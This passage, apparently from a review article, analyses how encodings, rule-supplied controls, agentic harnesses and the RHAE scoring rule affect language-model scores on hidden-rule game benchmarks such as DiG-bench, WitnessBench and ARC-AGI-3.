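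The change also reversed the order of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. This is weaker evidence than the drops in score, because the two models were only about two points apart in each condition and their scores varied by three or four points from run to run.

Ning and colleagues don't make clear whether the models received the raw grid as numbers or as an image. They call it a "raw grid" in the main text and "pixel input" in a caption, and their appendix includes only the prompt for the character board. They liken their most basic harness to that of ARC-AGI-3, which hints at numbers, since *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness sends frames as grids of numbers. But they also write that a different harness in their comparison received raw image frames, which hints at an image.

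If the model received the grid as numbers, the test compares two text encodings and doesn't test vision. If it received an image, the test measures the visual confound described in the previous section. In either case, the model had to find the paths, dots and walls among 4,096 cells before it could reason about a rule, whereas on the character board these were already labeled.

The character board also comes with text that gives the grid size, the coordinates of the start and end, the path so far and the last change. If this text was removed along with the board, some of the lost points reflect the missing information and not just a display that was harder to read. Testing a version that kept the text and replaced only the board would show how many points were lost for each reason.

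### Images for the rule, text for the answer

Several studies have found that images, which keep vertical neighbours next to each other, help with at least part of the task, although text has looked like the safer choice so far.

Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, split ARC puzzles into two steps. The model first wrote down a rule from the examples and then applied it to the test grid. The researchers varied the encoding separately for each step:

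| Model | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

(In the paper's prose, Gemini's scores are two points higher in each of the first two columns.) Deriving the rule from images raised every model's score by 3 to 3.5 points. Applying the rule in images lowered scores by 7 to 20 points, because the models confused cells with their neighbours.

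The gain is consistent but small. Judging by the scores, the set appears to have 400 puzzles, so three points would be 12 more solutions. The gain may not come from images alone, because all the models saw the examples as text when they applied the rule. Those that had derived the rule from images therefore saw both versions, while the others saw the text twice.

Wen and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining formats. On one puzzle, they measured the share of cells the model filled in correctly. The median was about 0.42 with images alone and 0.69 with an image and three text formats together, though even 0.69 would count as a failure under ARC's scoring. The row and column formats together, without an image, did worst at about 0.33, but one badly mistaken rule affected roughly half of those results.

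A larger study checked both the answers and the stated rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models the 480 tasks of ConceptARC as number grids and as images. They asked for a rule in plain language along with the answer. People then judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind:

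| Model | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, images | Correct grid, images with Python | Intended rule, images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

The very low image scores understate how well these models grasped the puzzles. With Python, Gemini stated the intended rule for image puzzles four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, and they had to write their answers as numbers even when the puzzle came as an image. With Python, they could use computer-vision software to make up for some of this.

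Across all the settings Beger and colleagues judged, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 tasks from text and 281 from images. The figures were 346 and 83 for Claude, and 326 and 140 for Gemini. These results do not support the view that images are generally better for finding rules. The small advantage for images that Zhang and colleagues found may depend on their prompts, or on the model also seeing the text. In both studies, models lost much of their score between finding a rule in an image and writing out an exact grid.

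### Images and the context window

Games make different demands from puzzles with fixed examples. The player doesn't have to write out a grid, but it has to remember many past states. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 and found a large advantage for images under these conditions. (Their harness, VISTA, is not the VISTA-Bench of the previous section.)

The model had an RHAE score of 13.33 with the official harness, which sends each frame as a text grid. It scored 47.32 when Han and colleagues replaced the grids with images. The change of encoding may not explain the whole difference, because the official run used OpenAI's API and theirs used a coding tool. They therefore treat the official figure as an outside reference.

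Better eyesight is one possible explanation, but the context window offers another. A 64×64 grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as an image. A single action can produce several frames, and the official harness passes on up to seven of them. It keeps 175,000 tokens of history and then drops the oldest turns. In the worst case, this leaves room for the following:

| | Text grids | Images |
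|---|---|---|
| Tokens for seven frames | about 28,000 | about 2,200 |
| Observations that fit in 175,000 tokens | about 6 | about 80 |

A player that can look back over only six actions will struggle to find a rule, even if it reads the grid well. Han and colleagues also suspect that using fewer tokens contributed to the gain.

Their later results fit this explanation. Longer limits, a continuous conversation and written notes raised the image score from 47.32 to 70.05. Storing all past frames so that the model could search and enlarge them raised it to 94.10. Adding the last part of the harness, a tool that reads exact pixel values, raised it to 99.00.

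When the researchers then put text grids back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with images, but it took slightly more actions and used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. Once the harness managed the model's memory, the encoding mainly affected token use. With scores this close to 100, though, a difference in performance would be hard to detect. The models were also released after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data.

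The final five points came from a tool that turns parts of a picture back into numbers, which suggests that the model still had trouble reading fine detail in images. Frames of 256 pixels per side worked about as well as frames of 512, but frames of 128 did worse. Redrawing the games in three dimensions lowered the score to 84.12.

DiG-bench largely avoids the memory problem because its strings are short, not because it has no pictures. A text game with a large board could easily run into it.

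### Clues in the characters

An encoding can also make a test easier than the designer intended. In one of Beger and colleagues' tasks, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini received the colours as numbers and proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour value, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but it relied on the arbitrary order of the numbers, and someone looking at the colours would not have thought of it.

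Shortcuts of this kind were common. About 27% of o3's correct answers from text came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw images and couldn't have used the numbers. The researchers also had to leave the rules for around 19% of the people's correct answers out of the analysis, mostly because the rule was missing or unclear.

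To see whether models depended on the digits themselves, Beger and colleagues replaced each one with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. The grids and the rules stayed the same. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each set:

| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

They conclude that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the usual number format. That is plausible, but a tokeniser may also divide rows of punctuation differently from rows of digits, which could make the symbols harder for any model to read. Testing several sets of symbols, including letters, would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, part of the usual score depends on an arbitrary choice of characters.

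Designers of text games face the same risk, particularly when they add a legend. Ning and colleagues state that nothing in their board text reveals a hidden rule, but their description of it includes a list of "mandatory dots" and whether the path has visited each one. If the model sees that label, it doesn't have to discover that the path must pass through the dots.

For most hidden-rule text games, a tester could easily check whether the score depends on the notation by rerunning the same game with the symbols shuffled and neutral names in the legend. A large drop in the score would show that the model had been relying on the original notation or that it found the new symbols harder to read. The check wouldn't work for a game such as DiG-bench's P-20, where the meanings of the words are part of the puzzle.

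## Testing whether finding the rules is the hard part

When a game is written as text, a model can't lose because it misread an image. It may still lose because it planned badly, forgot what it learned or made a mistake carrying out a sound plan. To test whether finding the rules is the hard part, researchers can run a rule-supplied control, in which the model plays the same game again with the true rules written in the prompt.

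For the toy game described earlier, the prompt would say what keys 1 and 2 do and that BBB wins. The player would still have to work out which keys to press. If a model loses the original game but wins this version, it can plan and act well enough to win once it knows the rules.

A second loss, after the model has been told the rules, is harder to interpret because it shows that the model has some other problem, but not that it could have found the rules. Suppose a model finds the rules 20% of the time and wins 20% of the time when it knows them. It wins 4% of games when it isn't told the rules and 20% when it is. It still loses most games after being told the rules, even though it is just as bad at finding them as at using them.

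### The DiG-bench rerun

Battleday and colleagues ran the control on all 70 DiG-bench games with one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They added a short plain-language description of each game and otherwise kept the conditions the same. The description covered how the game behaves and what counts as winning, but left out strategies, tactics and sequences of moves. Gemini won 18 games without the description and 69 with it.

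With the rules, Gemini won 51 of the 52 games it had lost without them. It lost only the remaining game, and the rules helped there too. It completed seven of the eight levels in 1,558 steps, compared with two levels in 1,039 steps without the rules. Battleday and colleagues don't explain what stopped it on the last level.

When the prompt included the rules, Gemini also almost stopped using creative mode, the sandbox for experiments. It had probably used the sandbox mainly to find out how the games worked, because a player who used it to rehearse difficult moves would still have a reason to do so after learning the rules.

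Gemini played some games more than once, and a game counts as won if Gemini won it in any run, which slightly inflates its total. But four of its runs counted as losses because they hit a cost limit. Neither detail could plausibly explain a difference of 51 games.

### Adding a control text

The DiG-bench prompt with rules was also longer than the ordinary prompt, and extra text alone might help a model by leading it to play more carefully. Ning and colleagues therefore compared three conditions on WitnessBench: no extra text, a card with the game's true rules, and a control text of the same length that contains none of the game's rules.

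Both texts tell the model which direction each movement key stands for. The control text then gives general advice, such as to compare the board before and after each test and to delete a rule as soon as an observation contradicts it. The researchers used the eight public validation games, to avoid leaking the rules of the private ones, and ran each game five times. The scores below are for action efficiency (RHAE) over the first five levels:

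| Model | No extra text | Control text | Rules | Runs with all five levels solved, control text | Same, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on other hidden-rule games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 8 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 34 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

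The control text raised every score a little. The rules added a further 34 points for Opus 5 and 30 for GPT-6 Astra, so the card's content mattered more than its length for these two models. The untrained Qwen gained only one point, less than the variation between its runs.

With the control text, Opus 5 already solved all five levels in 34 of 40 runs, so the 34 points don't mean that it had failed to find the rules in a third of its games. Being given the rules mostly saved it the actions it would have spent on experiments. DiG-bench doesn't penalise experiments within the step limit, so Gemini's rise from 18 wins to 69 comes from games that it had failed to win. Finding the rules was hard for both models, but Opus 5 mostly still won, only more slowly, while Gemini usually lost.

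The score of 97.8 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model with the rule card has a large advantage over the people behind the human reference counts. Those people had to discover the rules themselves, and their counts include failed attempts and resets.

The first five levels use small boards, so the control doesn't test the harder planning that later levels require. Opus 5 solved fewer than five of the 20 levels on average in the private games when it wasn't given the rules. With the rules, it might solve the rest, or it might still get stuck on the larger boards.

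The settings may have contributed to Qwen's poor results. Ning and colleagues switched off its thinking mode and limited each response to 8,192 tokens. Opus 5 did well under the same limits, but a smaller model may need more written reasoning to plan a path. Qwen couldn't make much use of the rules in this set-up, but it might do better with thinking switched on.

### Similar scores with different causes

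The two versions of Qwen show that an ordinary score can miss a large difference in ability. Ning and colleagues trained one version by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving levels in games with other rules. When given the control text, the trained version solved all five levels in eight runs and the untrained version in six. When given the rules, the trained version did so in 31 runs and the untrained version again in six. Training had made the model much better at acting on rules, but it still failed to find them in most games.

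It might have done even better with a higher token limit. When it had the rules, 57% of its responses contained no plan because it ran out of tokens while reasoning about the rules. Each time, the harness played a random move.

Results from older text adventures show a similar split. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, had models play 25 games from the company Infocom, with and without the official hint booklets in the prompt. These models made similar progress without the hints:

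| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |

The hints differ from the DiG-bench rule texts. They are often cryptic, they help with what to do as well as with how the game works, and a model has to find the relevant one in a long document. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini would have looked about equally good at playing to anyone who saw only the scores without hints.

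Memory was a separate problem in these games. In *Wishbringer*, most models struggled to get back down a cliff they had climbed, even though they only had to reverse their earlier directions, which were still in the context window.

Dividing a model's wins without the rules by its wins with them measures how often it finds the rules only if finding the rules and acting on them are independent from game to game. The ratio is 18/69, or 0.26, for Gemini on DiG-bench and 34/40, or 0.85, for Opus 5 on WitnessBench. For the untrained Qwen, it is 6/6, which would mean that the weakest model always finds the rules. More likely, a few games are easy in every respect and Qwen wins those either way. The ratio is not a useful estimate for a model that rarely wins even with the rules.

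A model may also gain little from being told the rules because it already knew them. *Gym-V* (2026) found that agents playing 2048 did nearly as well when they saw only the recent history as when they also saw the rules. *Gym-V* interprets this as implicit rule discovery, but 2048 is famous, and the model may have recognised it. Half of the WitnessBench validation games combine publicly documented rules from *The Witness*, so a model could already know those rules too. This is much less likely in DiG-bench, whose games are new.

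Outside text games, acting on a rule can be much harder than learning it. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents arbitrary rules for tasks on a computer or with a simulated robot, and asked them about the rules before they acted. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about the robot tasks correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. The agents did need the rules, since success without them was at most 8%. The robot tasks require reading camera images and making precise movements, which text games do not.

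Having to act can lower scores in text games too. In HERO'S JOURNEY, Zheng and colleagues also compared naming the right item or procedure in a single answer with acting on it over many turns. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with a single answer, by 0.10 on attribute tasks and 0.27 on procedural tasks. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.20 higher with a single answer on attribute tasks but 0.11 lower on procedural ones. Models can score higher when acting because the game allows further attempts and gives partial credit for them, so the difference between the two scores is only a rough measure of execution.

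### What else the supplied text changes

The DiG-bench result rules out the idea that Gemini knew the rules and mostly failed at planning. It doesn't show which part of the description helped, because the text gave the model several pieces of information at once.

*ARC-AGI-3* treats modelling the environment and setting a goal as separate abilities, and players can get stuck on either one. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examines people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3 games, along with the records of language models. It notes 79 occasions when people said they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation to offer, and 57 when people hadn't determined the goal. For the models, the counts were 29 and 83. The models may have understood more rules, or they may have been quicker to offer a wrong explanation. Either way, uncertainty about the goal was common, and supplying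 the win condition removes it.

The description also supplies concepts. In game P-21, the player sees characters such as "n", "v" and "~". A player who is told that "vvv" is a barrier and that "n" builds bridges no longer has to work out what kinds of things these characters represent. Coming up with the idea of a bridge may be harder than testing how long the bridge is. Someone who counts finding the right concept as part of discovery won't see this as a flaw in the control, but a researcher who wants to know which part of discovery fails needs to separate finding concepts from testing their details.

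Supplied rules also reduce the need for memory, because they stay in the prompt, while a player who discovers a rule has to remember it. *Guessing Without Momentum* used AI agents that could read the games' source code to examine 109 unfinished plays of ARC-AGI-3 games. The largest group, 38 plays, failed mainly because the model had a wrong theory of the level. In six others, the model lost rules it had already learned when the harness cut its history. Writing the rules in the prompt would have helped in both groups, even though the model had already found them in the second.

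Gemini's history always fitted in its context window on DiG-bench, so it can't have lost rules in this way. But Battleday and colleagues had the impression that it played worse as the history grew. A player who knows the rules can skip most experiments and finish sooner, which could help even if the model's planning and memory stay the same. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of a slip that ruins the run. A player would then complete 1,000 steps without a slip 37% of the time, but 200 steps 82% of the time. DiG-bench players have several lives, so the real effect is probably smaller.

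Finally, the DiG-bench control gave the rules to only one model, Gemini. Opus 5, a stronger player, won 50 of the 70 games without the rules, and nobody has checked whether it would win the other 20 with them. It may have lost those games for reasons other than not finding the rules. However, Gemini's 69 wins show that a model that knows the rules can win nearly all of the 20.

### Conditions that would separate the explanations

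Researchers could supply the parts of the description one at a time. In the toy game, this might look as follows:

| Added to the prompt | Text for the toy game | What a large gain would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alone | "Reach BBB" | The model had not worked out what to aim for |
| Vocabulary alone | "Strings can rotate, and letters can flip" | It had lacked the right concepts |
| Mechanics without the goal | What keys 1 and 2 do | It had not worked out how the game behaves |
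| Log of experiments | The careful player's first seven moves and their results | It had chosen poor experiments |
| Rules after a failed run | The full rules, with the long history kept | It had lacked the rules, and the long history was no obstacle |
| Rules and a plan | The full rules, and "press 2, 1, 2" | It had trouble planning |

The researchers should compare the last row with the rules alone and give each of the other conditions a control text of matching length. They would also need to combine some rows. For example, the log shows how both keys work but never shows a win, so a model could understand it completely and still not know the goal.

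Using a log can also put a model at a disadvantage. In the study by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o did worse with another copy's experiments than with its own. They took this design from studies of human learning, in which people also benefited little from experiments that others had chosen. A model that fails with a log may therefore be poor at drawing conclusions, or it may have needed the notes that went with the experiments. Testing the log with and without notes would help show which explanation is right.

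Researchers could separate the effects of rules and memory by borrowing the design of *RPMS* (2026), a study of agents that plan household tasks. It tested agents with neither rules nor a memory store, with each alone, and with both. Llama 3.1 8B completed 36% of the tasks with neither, 51% with rules and 60% with both. In a hidden-rule game, the memory store could be a notebook that keeps whatever the model has learned. If the rules helped much less once the model had a notebook, part of their benefit must have come from reducing how much it had to remember.

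Researchers could also simplify the execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the model both the knowledge and the plan, so a failure can't come from missing knowledge or a bad plan. On each turn, the model only has to look up listed values and add them to a running total. Researchers could instead write out the rules and the starting position and ask for all the winning moves in one answer. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) found that models did much better on decision problems when the problems were written out than when the models had to act turn by turn. Its interactive version could also hide information that the model had to spend turns uncovering, so a game version of this test should supply the same rules in both forms.

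A model that wins a WitnessBench game with the rule card may be relying partly on what it knows about *The Witness*. To check whether the model follows the card, the designers could change the rule and the card together but keep the board, so that this knowledge would no longer be enough. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check by writing three versions of the rule for each task, which require different behaviour in the same starting situation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three on 38% of the computer tasks, half its success rate under a single version.

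## How harnesses, tools and scoring rules change the result

In a hidden-rule game, the harness determines how much of its earlier play a model can see, whether it may run code, and when a run has to stop. A scoring rule then turns the record of play into a number. Changing any of these can greatly change the score, even with the same model and game.

### One turn of a basic harness

In the basic harness that Battleday and colleagues used for DiG-bench, a turn goes like this:

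1. The harness adds the current state and the legal keys to the conversation.
2. The model reasons about what to do.
3. The model names exactly one legal key.
4. The game applies the key, and the harness appends the new state to the conversation.

On the careful player's sixth move in the toy game, the model would see AAB and the record of its first five moves. It might reason that key 2 did nothing at ABA and BAA but is untried at AAB, and answer "2". The new string, BAB, is then added to the record.

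Harnesses differ in how they handle a model's replies. The one in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* retries when a structured reply has invalid formatting, so a formatting error does not necessarily use up a move. In WitnessBench, the model can send a plan of up to 16 actions at once.

A more important difference is whether the model gets its reasoning from step 2 back in the next request. Some providers keep this reasoning private and return it in encrypted form, so the harness has to send it back. Battleday and colleagues' harness does this. If a harness doesn't, the model receives its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them.

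After move 6 of the toy game, the player guesses that key 2 works either when the last letter is B or when the string starts with AA, and plans to press 2 at BAB to choose between these two guesses. A model without its earlier reasoning would have to come up with both guesses and the test again. It might use more tokens to do this, or it might accept the first guess that fits and never run the test.

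Cutting old steps also removes evidence. If the harness kept only the last four moves, the model would see only moves 5 to 8 after move 8. In those moves, pressing key 2 changed the first letter all three times. This fits the rule "key 2 always flips the first letter", which moves 2 and 4 had already refuted.

### OpenAI's two settings

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning and cut old steps, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each action, the model kept only a record of its moves and brief notes.

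In July 2026, OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarised a conversation that had grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

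OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested. It reports results only for the two settings combined, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. But the model used fewer tokens in the new set-up, so the improvement is unlikely to come from working longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% applies only to the public games. Its official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish but sends to model providers' interfaces during tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Opus 5. The 30.2% appears in ARC Prize's *Results* in the same column as Sol's 7.8%, so the comparison mixes two sets of games as well as two harnesses.

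According to The Decoder, François Chollet responded that general settings are fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize has since made a similar comparison itself on the semi-private games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction:

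| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model's success seems to depend heavily on how much it reasons, but with the other harness, the effort setting hardly matters. Under Standard, the model also did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which stays available on later turns. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, and it runs each configuration only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

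ARC Prize now reports the two harnesses separately. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that the official leaderboard should use no special harness because scores from specially built ones don't carry over to new games. Its example was a harness from Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0.0% on BP35. The Duke researchers had worked with three other games and had no access to either TR87 or BP35. The harness therefore carried over to one new game but not the other, which is still a good reason to distrust a result from a handful of games.

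### Agentic harnesses on DiG-bench

Retained reasoning and compaction affect what a model remembers. An agentic harness also lets it write and run programs. Battleday and colleagues tested five such harnesses on the 20 games in DiG-bench's top two tiers. Each agent had its usual tools in a sealed environment and could reach the game only through the playing interface, in a single session, so it couldn't practise on a second copy.

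| Model | Agentic harness | Compared with the basic harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Prime Agent | No improvement |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | No improvement |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | PRO-LONG | No improvement |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | No basic run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | No basic run |

Kimi K3 did no better in Kimi Code than in the basic harness, even though it also had a larger context window there (one million tokens instead of 262,000). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played only with tools, so their scores can't show what the tools added.

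The test used only 20 games, and each model played most of them once, so it could easily miss a gain of one or two wins. It also provides little evidence about the memory problems that OpenAI found, because DiG-bench's basic harness already retains reasoning and kept the full history in about 94% of runs. The comparison mainly tests whether code, files and other tools help a model that can already remember its game.

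### Prime Agent on WitnessBench

On WitnessBench, the same Prime Agent harness made a large difference. It gives the model a Python session that stays open throughout the game, and programs running there can read the screen, submit moves and react to the results. Ning and colleagues ran it on the 17 private games and then rescored the same runs twice, each time leaving out some of the levels that the models had solved with code. The figures below are action-efficiency scores (RHAE) over the first five levels:

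| | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared harness, without code | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Prime Agent | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| Prime Agent, model-attended levels only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 23.5 |
| Prime Agent, levels with typed solutions only | 4.4 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

The two Opus models have only two Prime Agent runs per game instead of five, because Claude's content filter kept refusing requests.

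Opus 5's score drops from 30.6 to 11.3 with the minimal harness, which removes the readable board, the memory and other support. Most of the drop probably comes from losing the memory and other support, because Opus 5 scores almost the same from the raw grid as from the character board.

For the model-attended score, Ning and colleagues excluded a level if any of these was true:

- The program went on to solve it without calling the model again after the previous level.
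- A single piece of code made three or more failed submissions.
- A background program continued to play after the code that started it had finished.

For the typed-solution score, they also excluded every level on which code produced the winning moves, even if the model had thought of the rule and written the program itself, or had copied out a path that its program printed. They allowed code that only read the screen, since the shared harness already provides a readable board.

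These rules can treat very different behaviour alike. The board of three by three dots has 12 paths between opposite corners. A program could draw and submit all of them in 76 actions, well within the limit of 300, and win without the model learning anything about the rule. The model-attended score excludes such a win. Another model might notice that the valid paths all pass through the centre and write a program to find the shortest one. That model has discovered the rule and used code only to plan, but the typed-solution score excludes its win too.

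The drop from 55.3 to 4.4 therefore doesn't mean Opus 5 failed to find the rules. A board of five by five dots has 8,512 paths, far too many to submit one by one within 300 actions, so a program usually needs some idea of the rule to narrow them down.

The rescoring also gives zero to an excluded level and every later level in the same run. A model that solved all five levels as quickly as people do, but used code to find the path on the first, would score 0, although the first level normally accounts for only a fifteenth of the total. Ning and colleagues chose this penalty in advance because later solutions may depend on what the code found earlier.

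A model that turns to code early therefore loses almost all of its score. This may be why Opus 5 finishes below the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B in the last row, although the gap is also small compared with the variation between runs. Ning and colleagues stress that the rescored figures are not estimates of how the models would play without code. For Opus 5, the 30.6 from the shared harness is a better guide to that, because the model had to play without code from the start.

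### Why code might help in one benchmark and not the other

One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that WitnessBench games are much easier for a program to search. Every rule in them is a condition on a path, so a program can list the paths on a board, try many conditions and keep those that match the record of accepted and rejected paths.

DiG-bench's rules have no common form of this kind. A program is unlikely to find a rule such as "lilies grow only on the graves of roses" by searching unless the model has already thought of graves. A program may also add little once the model knows the rules, since Gemini won 69 of the 70 games without code when it had the rules in its prompt.

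GPT-6 Astra's play in the PRO-LONG harness shows how useful code can be in a game with a board. According to ARC Prize, in an ARC-AGI-3 maze with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. But PRO-LONG did not improve Gemini's results on DiG-bench.

But the two comparisons differ in other ways, too:

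- **Memory.** WitnessBench's shared harness appears to build each prompt afresh, with the board, up to eight recent actions, the last two attempts and at most 15 short rules that the model has saved. DiG-bench's basic harness keeps almost everything. Prime Agent may have helped on WitnessBench partly by giving the models a better memory.
- **Scoring.** Searching through paths inside a Python session uses no game actions. WitnessBench rewards a player for using fewer actions, while DiG-bench does not.
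- **Difficulty.** The DiG-bench comparison covers only the hardest games, and the WitnessBench scores cover only the opening levels.

Researchers could test the explanation by running Prime Agent on both benchmarks with code execution turned off and memory left on, then comparing the results with ordinary runs. If searchability is the reason, turning off code execution should lower performance much more on WitnessBench than on the other benchmark.

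### How the same play earns different scores

DiG-bench has the simpler scoring rule. A model wins a game by completing all its levels, and its score is the share of games it wins. A model that completes seven of eight levels gets no credit for that game. Extra steps within the limits do not lower the score.

RHAE gives credit for each level according to how many actions the model used. If people needed h actions on a level and the model needed a, the level score is

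s = min((h/a)², 1.15),

or 0 if the model didn't solve the level. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15, which would allow scores up to 1.32. Its text and the documentation from ARC Prize both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels completed, so a model can't make up for an unsolved level by being very fast on the others.

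Suppose a game has five levels and a model solves the first four, using twice as many actions as people did. Each solved level scores (1/2)² = 0.25. The weights of the solved levels add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and the weights of all five to 15, so the game score is

0.25 × 10/15 = 0.167, or 16.7%.

The weighted share of levels completed is 10/15, or 66.7%. An ordinary count would say that the model solved 80% of the levels, and DiG-bench's rule would call the game a loss. Other ways of playing the same game lead to equally different scores:

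| Play | Levels solved | Weighted completion | RHAE | Win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five levels, human pace | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| All five, twice the actions | 100% | 100% | 25% | Yes |
| First four, human pace | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | No |
| First four, twice the actions | 80% | 66.7% | 16.7% | No |
| First three, human pace | 60% | 40% | 40% | No |

A model that gets stuck after three levels can therefore outscore one that finishes the game slowly. *ARC-AGI-3* says it squares the ratio because a simple ratio would still give 50% to a player who used twice as many actions, and so wouldn't separate near-human play from clearly worse play. It gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes solve the early ones by chance.

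*momom2's shortform* objects that the rule punishes any play below the human level and hides how far a model exceeds it, which makes the score close to a binary measure of whether a model matches people. The table shows that "close to binary" is too strong for slow players, but the objection about play above the human level has become more important. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human reference, and the cap gives it almost no credit for this.

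The cap can even change the order of models. On WitnessBench, Ning and colleagues also calculated scores without the caps, and scores over all 20 levels:

| Model | RHAE, first five levels | Same, without caps | RHAE, all 20 levels | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 36.4 | 156.3 | 8.3 | 2 of 85 |
| Opus 5 | 30.6 | 210.9 | 9.4 | 2 of 85 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | 224.1 | 12.8 | 10 of 85 |

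Fable 5 ranks first of the three models on the headline score and last on the other two scores. A few levels can dominate the uncapped scores, so those scores aren't necessarily better. If people needed 100 actions on a level and a model happened to solve it in 10, that level would score 100 times as much as one solved at human pace.

### ARC Prize's revised human baseline

RHAE also depends on which human players are used to set h. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 1.0 (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). Since a revision on 14 April, h has come from the median player on each level, and the maximum level score has been 1.15 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026).

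ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly that could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. Also, a player who beat the reference by a wide margin on every level but one still couldn't reach 100%, because the old cap gave no extra credit for the fast levels.

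Suppose four people complete a level in 20, 24, 30 and 48 actions. The old reference is 24 actions. The new one is 30, because ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even. A model that uses 30 actions would have scored (24/30)², or 64%, before the revision and 100% after it.

However, if only two or three people complete a level, the median chosen this way is still the second-best player, so the reference doesn't change. This matters most on late levels, which have the most weight and the fewest finishers. In BP35, only two of 14 players completed the ninth and last level, which makes up a fifth of the game's score. ARC Prize puts the overall effect of the revision at about half a percentage point.

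Even the revised reference describes only successful players, because each level's median excludes people who gave up on that level. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model with that score would be playing about as well as the average tester, but it would seem far behind to anyone who took 100% to mean ordinary human performance.

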